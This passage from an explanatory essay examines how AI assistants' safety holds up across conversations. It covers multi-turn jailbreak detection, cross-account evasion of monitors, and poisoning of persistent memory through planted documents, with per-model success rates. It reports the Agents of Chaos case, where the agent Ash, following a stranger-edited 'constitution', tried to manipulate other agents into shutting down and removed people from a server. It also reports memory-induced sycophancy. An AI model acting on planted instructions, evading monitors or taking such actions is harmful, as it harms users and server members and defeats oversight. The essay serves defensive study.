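OpenAI uses this kind of memory to protect users as well as to stop them harming others. Its May 2026 post reporting safer replies in long conversations also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. A user might show signs in one conversation of wanting to hurt someone, then ask a related but ordinary-looking question in the next. With the note in its context, ChatGPT can refuse to give dangerous details or try to calm the situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them for personalisation.

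In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and again gives no starting rates. If the figures are relative, an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 91%. Either way, the results are good evidence that remembering earlier conversations helps the model respond safely.

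The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them. The system currently covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it does not address most of the jailbreaks in the experiments on gradual escalation. OpenAI may extend the approach to biology and cybersecurity.

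#### Judging the course of a conversation

A safety system can also make better use of the current conversation. TRACE, the defence that Miah and colleagues tested, trains a model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. The model first lists which of 11 signs of manipulation are present, such as gradual escalation or building rapport. It then scores an innocent and a hostile reading of what the user wants, rates the conversation's risk from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer fully, answer with caution or decline.

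Training with TRACE lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best of the six other defences tested lowered it to 31.4%. The training used conversations from five of the attacks, but it also worked well against the other two, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training lowered the average on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

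TRACE did so without making the model refuse honest requests more often. On two sets of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the model complied fully 93.3% of the time with TRACE and 93.0% without it. With the best competing defence, the figure was only 53.1%, so much of that defence's safety came from needless refusals. Miah and colleagues attribute TRACE's result to its comparison of innocent and hostile readings, since a model that looks only for hostile intent will find some in any question about poison or explosives.

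TRACE also shows that a reset can deprive the defender of evidence. During attacks, it found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It answered fully in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns. It therefore had more evidence in longer conversations, and an attacker can return it to the first turn by opening a new one. Some of the increase would occur even if TRACE couldn't see earlier messages, because the attackers ask for harmful things more openly in later ones. Showing TRACE the late messages alone could separate the two effects.

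Both models are small, and all the attacks were in English. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the list of signs might find ways around it.

### Who is the same person?

Remembering a user's failed attempts is of little use if the user can return under another identity. *TwinGate* (2026) describes spreading requests over sessions or identities as "effectively resetting the defender's memory". It proposes a defence that looks for related requests in anonymous traffic. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) takes a similar approach, searching stored requests for related ones before judging a new request.

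Related requests may come from one attacker with several accounts or from several honest people with the same need, and the text alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues proved that if an attacker can use unlinkable accounts, retry, and learn from what the monitor blocks, no monitor limited to the requests and the visible account information can keep both attacks and false blocks rare.

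They also tested this on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of functionality. Even with exact information about what each request contributed, a monitor's results depended on how it kept its records. A single record for all users stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the honest requests. A separate record for each account blocked no honest requests but missed every attack in which each request came from a new account. Only a monitor with information about which answers ended up with the same person could stop all the attacks without blocking anyone else.

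The tasks were artificial, and Sun and colleagues had to construct the honest requests, so their percentages don't estimate what a real service would face, but the difficulty is general. Linking accounts through payment details or identity checks would help, and so would making new accounts expensive. These measures would also make the manipulator lose more when an attempt fails, which made a large difference in the earlier calculation.

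### False alarms and privacy

A monitor with memory also retains its mistakes. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads whole conversations. On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

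Jailbreaks made up 42% of that benchmark, but they are surely much rarer in ordinary use. If they were one in a thousand conversations, then out of a million conversations the detector would catch 921 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 28,000 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only about 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 96% on the benchmark.

Honest users also accumulate false flags over repeated conversations. With a 2.8% chance of a false flag each time, someone who has a hundred harmless conversations has a 94% chance of at least one flag. If the company suspended accounts after a single flag, it would eventually suspend nearly everyone. If it waited for three flags, it would still suspend about half of users by their hundredth harmless conversation. The real rate of false flags may be lower, since the benchmark included harmless conversations designed to resemble attacks.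 But some people, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses every week, are probably falsely flagged more often than others, and waiting for several flags protects them least.

Repetition is still somewhat informative. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 replies in 705 conversations for signs that a chatbot might be harming someone psychologically. The signs tended to recur in neighbouring replies and to appear together. The paper treats repeated signs as a reason to follow a conversation more closely, though it considers a single sign insufficient evidence of harm.

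Some tests also make such detectors look better than they are. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that in an older dataset, CoSafe, every unsafe session had three user turns and every safe one had one. A program could get a perfect score on CoSafe by counting turns, but if a company used that program, it would flag everyone who had a long conversation.

The company's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag's accuracy. A safety summary makes ChatGPT more careful in certain replies, so a false alarm may result in an over-cautious answer, while a suspension can make the user lose months of saved work. The weaker the evidence, the milder the response should be, although mild responses also do less to deter someone who keeps trying.

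The monitor reduces privacy even if it makes no mistakes. A company has to keep some record of what people said to connect this week's question with last week's, and the conversations that matter most for safety are often the ones people least want kept. OpenAI's limits on how long it keeps notes and how it uses them protect some privacy, but they also limit what the system can catch. A manipulator who waits until a note expires still benefits from a reset. Stronger identity checks would block another way to evade the system, but they would also shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner.

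## What changes when the assistant remembers between conversations?

ChatGPT's safety summaries carry a warning from one conversation to the next. Ordinary memory features carry over much more, including the user's preferences, projects and opinions. Companies add these features so that people don't have to repeat themselves in every chat. But the first premise of the argument for resets fails for saved notes, because opening a new conversation doesn't clear them.

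### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory has three steps: writing an entry, storing it, and putting it back into the context later. In assistants such as ChatGPT, the model can write an entry during the conversation by calling a memory tool. In others, such as the open-source Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations in which an agent writes to memory. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, the agent may have standing instructions to save whatever seems important, the system may save a summary when it compacts the context, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, a model judges what is worth keeping.

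The system stores the entry outside the model, in a database or a set of text files. OpenClaw, for example, keeps a long-term memory file and a log for each day.

In a later session, the software puts some of the entries back into the context. According to Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, ChatGPT supplies every saved memory, while Mem0 selects the entries closest in meaning to the user's message. If M is everything in the store and R(x, M) is the part that the software selects for the message x, a new conversation starts from

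p(y | x, R(x, M)).

The distribution of replies equals p(y | x, ∅), the result of a full reset, only if the software selects no memories. A false entry can therefore go unused for weeks and then affect a reply when the user raises a related subject. *MemoryGraft* (2025), which planted false records of past successes in an agent's memory, found that their influence lasts until someone cleans or rebuilds the store.

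Clearing the official memory may not protect an agent that uses tools. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) points out that a file in a shared folder or a row in a database can also carry influence into a later session, often with no record of which conversation produced it.

### Deleting a memory from ChatGPT

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have persistent memory. In ChatGPT it is on by default, according to Popular Science, although OpenAI leaves the newest version off in its healthcare and regulated workspaces.

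OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes how the memory feature has changed. The first version, in 2024, mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. The 2026 version relies on this process and keeps revising what it has gathered from many conversations. OpenAI released this version first to paying subscribers in the United States.

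Deleting a memory takes more effort than starting a new chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete the chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject but doesn't delete the source.

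Users can still get a nearly complete reset by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized" before it starts. This chat doesn't use existing memories or create new ones, though OpenAI may still supply limited safety information in rare, high-risk situations.

### False memories planted through a document

Memory poisoning means getting a system to save false or hostile content that affects later sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues studied a version in which the manipulator never talks to the assistant. The manipulator adds text to a document that the user later asks the assistant to read, and the text induces the assistant to save a false memory about the user. In a mild case, the assistant saves that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which could bias its shopping advice for months.

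The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Five hundred of these concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned actions an agent might take. The researchers then tested 400 of the memories in new conversations without the document. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory with its own memory tool, and how often a retrieved memory affected a later session on a related subject.

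| Model | Saved, conversation | Saved, actions | Used once retrieved, conversation | Used once retrieved, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

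Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly by rarely saving false memories about actions. When one was in its context, it acted on it in 60% of the related tasks. Multiplying its rates for saving (6.5%), retrieval (94%) and use (60%) gives about a 4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Across the models, this chance ranged from 3% to 66% for action memories and from 41% to 74% for conversation memories.

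A model that selected memories for the assistant retrieved the false one in 90 to 98% of later conversations on related subjects, but in 3 to 18% of those on unrelated subjects. In the unrelated conversations, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's, which separated documents from instructions differently. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the action memories even in more permissive set-ups, so its training probably helps too.

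The team also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that these attacks also work on real products but don't show that nearly every attempt would succeed. They tested Gemini only in the laboratory. The study dates from May 2026, before OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory in June.

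### Agents that write and retrieve more freely

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, in June 2026. Both ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, with their default instructions, so the differences come from how each agent handles memory. In each of the benchmark's 3,240 cases, the agent encounters false or hostile text during a task, then receives a related request in a new session.

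| Agent | False content saved | Later session affected, if saved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The gap in saving was widest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction: OpenClaw saved 8.3% of these and Hermes 64.5%.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two agents save and retrieve memories. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it condenses its memory sooner, which gives false content another chance to enter. It also loads its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves an entry only if the agent decides to search for it. Hermes has these features because they help with long tasks, so making it safer might also make it less useful.

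The two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much each design choice contributes. In the tests with email, web pages and Slack (a workplace chat platform), the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the gap may not hold for other models.

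### How long one planted instruction lasts

Both studies looked at a single later conversation. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through long series of tasks, each in a new session. The attacker planted an instruction once, in something the agent read during the first session, and did nothing more. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, in 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions. For the last column, another model first tuned the planted text to the memory system.

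| Memory system | Instruction saved | Later tasks affected | Series with any later effect | Same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, but its later effects varied widely. Graphiti often stored the complete text but returned only short facts that left the instruction out. Even when a system returned the untuned instruction, the agent acted on it in less than a quarter of the tasks.

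In longer series that mixed different kinds of work, the planted instruction's effect faded over successive sessions for every system except Letta. Letta keeps a core memory permanently in the context, and the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's agent never acted on the instruction in a later session. With the other four systems, the instruction affected between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks. A well-used memory offers some protection because harmless entries compete with the planted one for a place in the context, but at least one later task still went wrong in 45% of the series with Memora.

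A planted instruction can also multiply, because if an agent acts on it, the software may save a record of the action, which then looks like a precedent. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that brought back planted content included such later copies, and 63% did with the tuned text. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another project, Zombie Agents, that studied how later memory updates can renew planted content.

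### The constitution that a stranger could edit

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week experiment in which researchers tried to break AI agents. One researcher, Negev, who was not the owner of the agent Ash, proposed that they write a "constitution" together for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. Negev could still edit the document, which was on GitHub, and so could influence Ash without changing its memory again.

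Negev then added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Negev also added a list of banned members with invented reasons, and Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link without being told to.

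Shapira, Wendler and colleagues present this as a way for an outsider to keep control over an agent. A reset would have removed the conversation in which Ash agreed to the plan, but not the link, through which Negev could change Ash's instructions at any time. However, Negev still had to prompt the agent. Ash acted on a holiday after being reminded to check the constitution, and on the bans after being asked to enforce them.

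### Planting a memory and grooming an assistant

The poisoning experiments test planting, in which a manipulator gets one false entry into the memory and waits. Grooming would mean influencing an assistant a little in each of many sessions, until it did something it would have refused at the start. Planting doesn't require the assistant to trust anyone, and its victim is usually the user, whose assistant now has false information. Someone who groomed a personal assistant would usually be its own user, trying to get past its safeguards. But an agent like Ash talks to many people and has one memory, so a stranger could groom it while it acts for somebody else. Dash and colleagues left shared memories out of their study.

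In theory, grooming could work well even if memory preserves influence poorly. In the earlier toy example, five turns of manipulation added 2.5 to log-odds that started at −5, and a complete reset then returned them to −5. Suppose instead that memory carries a share r of the accumulated influence into the next session. With repeated sessions, the influence approaches

2.5 / (1 − r).

| Share carried over | Eventual chance of compliance |
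|---|---|
| 0% (complete reset) | 7.6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | over 99.9% |

The figures are invented, and the example assumes that nothing fades within a session, but it shows which quantity an experiment on grooming would have to estimate. Researchers could build trust with an assistant over many sessions and then make a request that it normally refuses. They could compare its response with its responses to the same request after an equal number of neutral sessions and after none.

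Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether repeated manipulation across sessions makes an assistant easier to influence. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes an agent to a hostile instruction in one session and tests the agent in another. *Bad Memory* (2026) retests a planted instruction after a harmless session. Yang and colleagues leave repeated planting to future work. Azarafrooz's benchmark includes attacks spread over dozens of sessions, but it measures whether a monitor notices them, not whether the assistant becomes easier to influence.

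Azarafrooz also cites a real espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the intrusion. Over many sessions, the attackers convinced the agent that it was doing authorised security testing. Azarafrooz attributes the campaign's success mainly to dividing the work into harmless-looking steps. This doesn't require the agent to remember anything, though the deception over many sessions resembles grooming.

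Experiments on remembered opinions come closer to testing long-con manipulation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that pressure on a model often ends with the user's request, but a remembered belief can keep influencing the model even when the user doesn't repeat it. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a stored belief or personal trait sways an answer that should be neutral.

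*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether an assistant's response to a user's mistaken belief in one conversation affects its sycophancy in a later one. With a memory system called Zep, the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% if the assistant had supported the belief and 15.7% if it had objected. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. With every system tested, sycophancy also fell sharply when the user had admitted the mistake. Memory can therefore preserve an assistant's resistance as well as a user's influence, while a complete reset erases both. A groomer would have to avoid provoking objections, because a record of them might make the assistant harder to manipulate in the next session.

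People with AI companions already do some of what grooming would involve, usually out of affection. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes users who write custom instructions and keep documents of shared memories to preserve or recover a companion's character. Some do this to counter drift or the company's guardrails. The study draws on a small sample and reports people's experiences, so it can't show whether safeguards weakened over time. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long records of conversation, cites a July 2026 study by Venkit and colleagues on behavioural drift in AI companions. But a companion can drift without anyone intending it, so a test of grooming would need to measure more than drift.

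### Defences for a memory

One defence is to record where each entry came from, so the system can treat a user's own statement differently from something it read on a web page. Dash and colleagues suggest giving less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantining them. Shnaidman's results on attributed claims support this idea. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents software that attaches source labels to stored text and restores them in later sessions. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later, and the saved label is supposed to connect the report to the forecast.

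Labels would do less against a groomer, because every entry would be correctly labeled as coming from the account's own user. They also would not have revealed part of the problem with Ash's constitution, a document that changed after Ash had saved the link to it. The software would have had to check who could edit the document each time Ash read it.

A second defence limits what the system may save. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 not to save memories at the request of outside documents, but this barely helped, and the model still saved 94.6% of the false memories about conversation. An automatically refined instruction lowered this to 1.2%, and the models could still save things when the user asked directly. But when the attacker adapted to the refined instruction, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

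Filters that look for hostile instructions in incoming text have a similar weakness. The best one Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences. They recommend checking each entry when the agent saves it, using a precise rule about what the agent may store. ChatGPT increasingly saves information without an explicit request, which is convenient for users but makes such a rule harder to apply.

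A monitor may have to compare sessions to detect slow influence. In Azarafrooz's tests, a monitor that read one session at a time and one that read the entire log at once each caught about half as many attacks when the evidence was spread over several sessions. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did best. The tests were early, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets, and used only Claude models as monitors.

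Finally, users can review what an assistant has saved. ChatGPT lets them read and correct a memory summary, and it sometimes lists the sources it used to personalise a reply. OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one companion user wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, while another preferred a list in which they could mark entries as outdated or wrong. Either would help users catch an obviously false preference. But someone reviewing Ash's memory file would have found only a link to a document that Ash had helped write.
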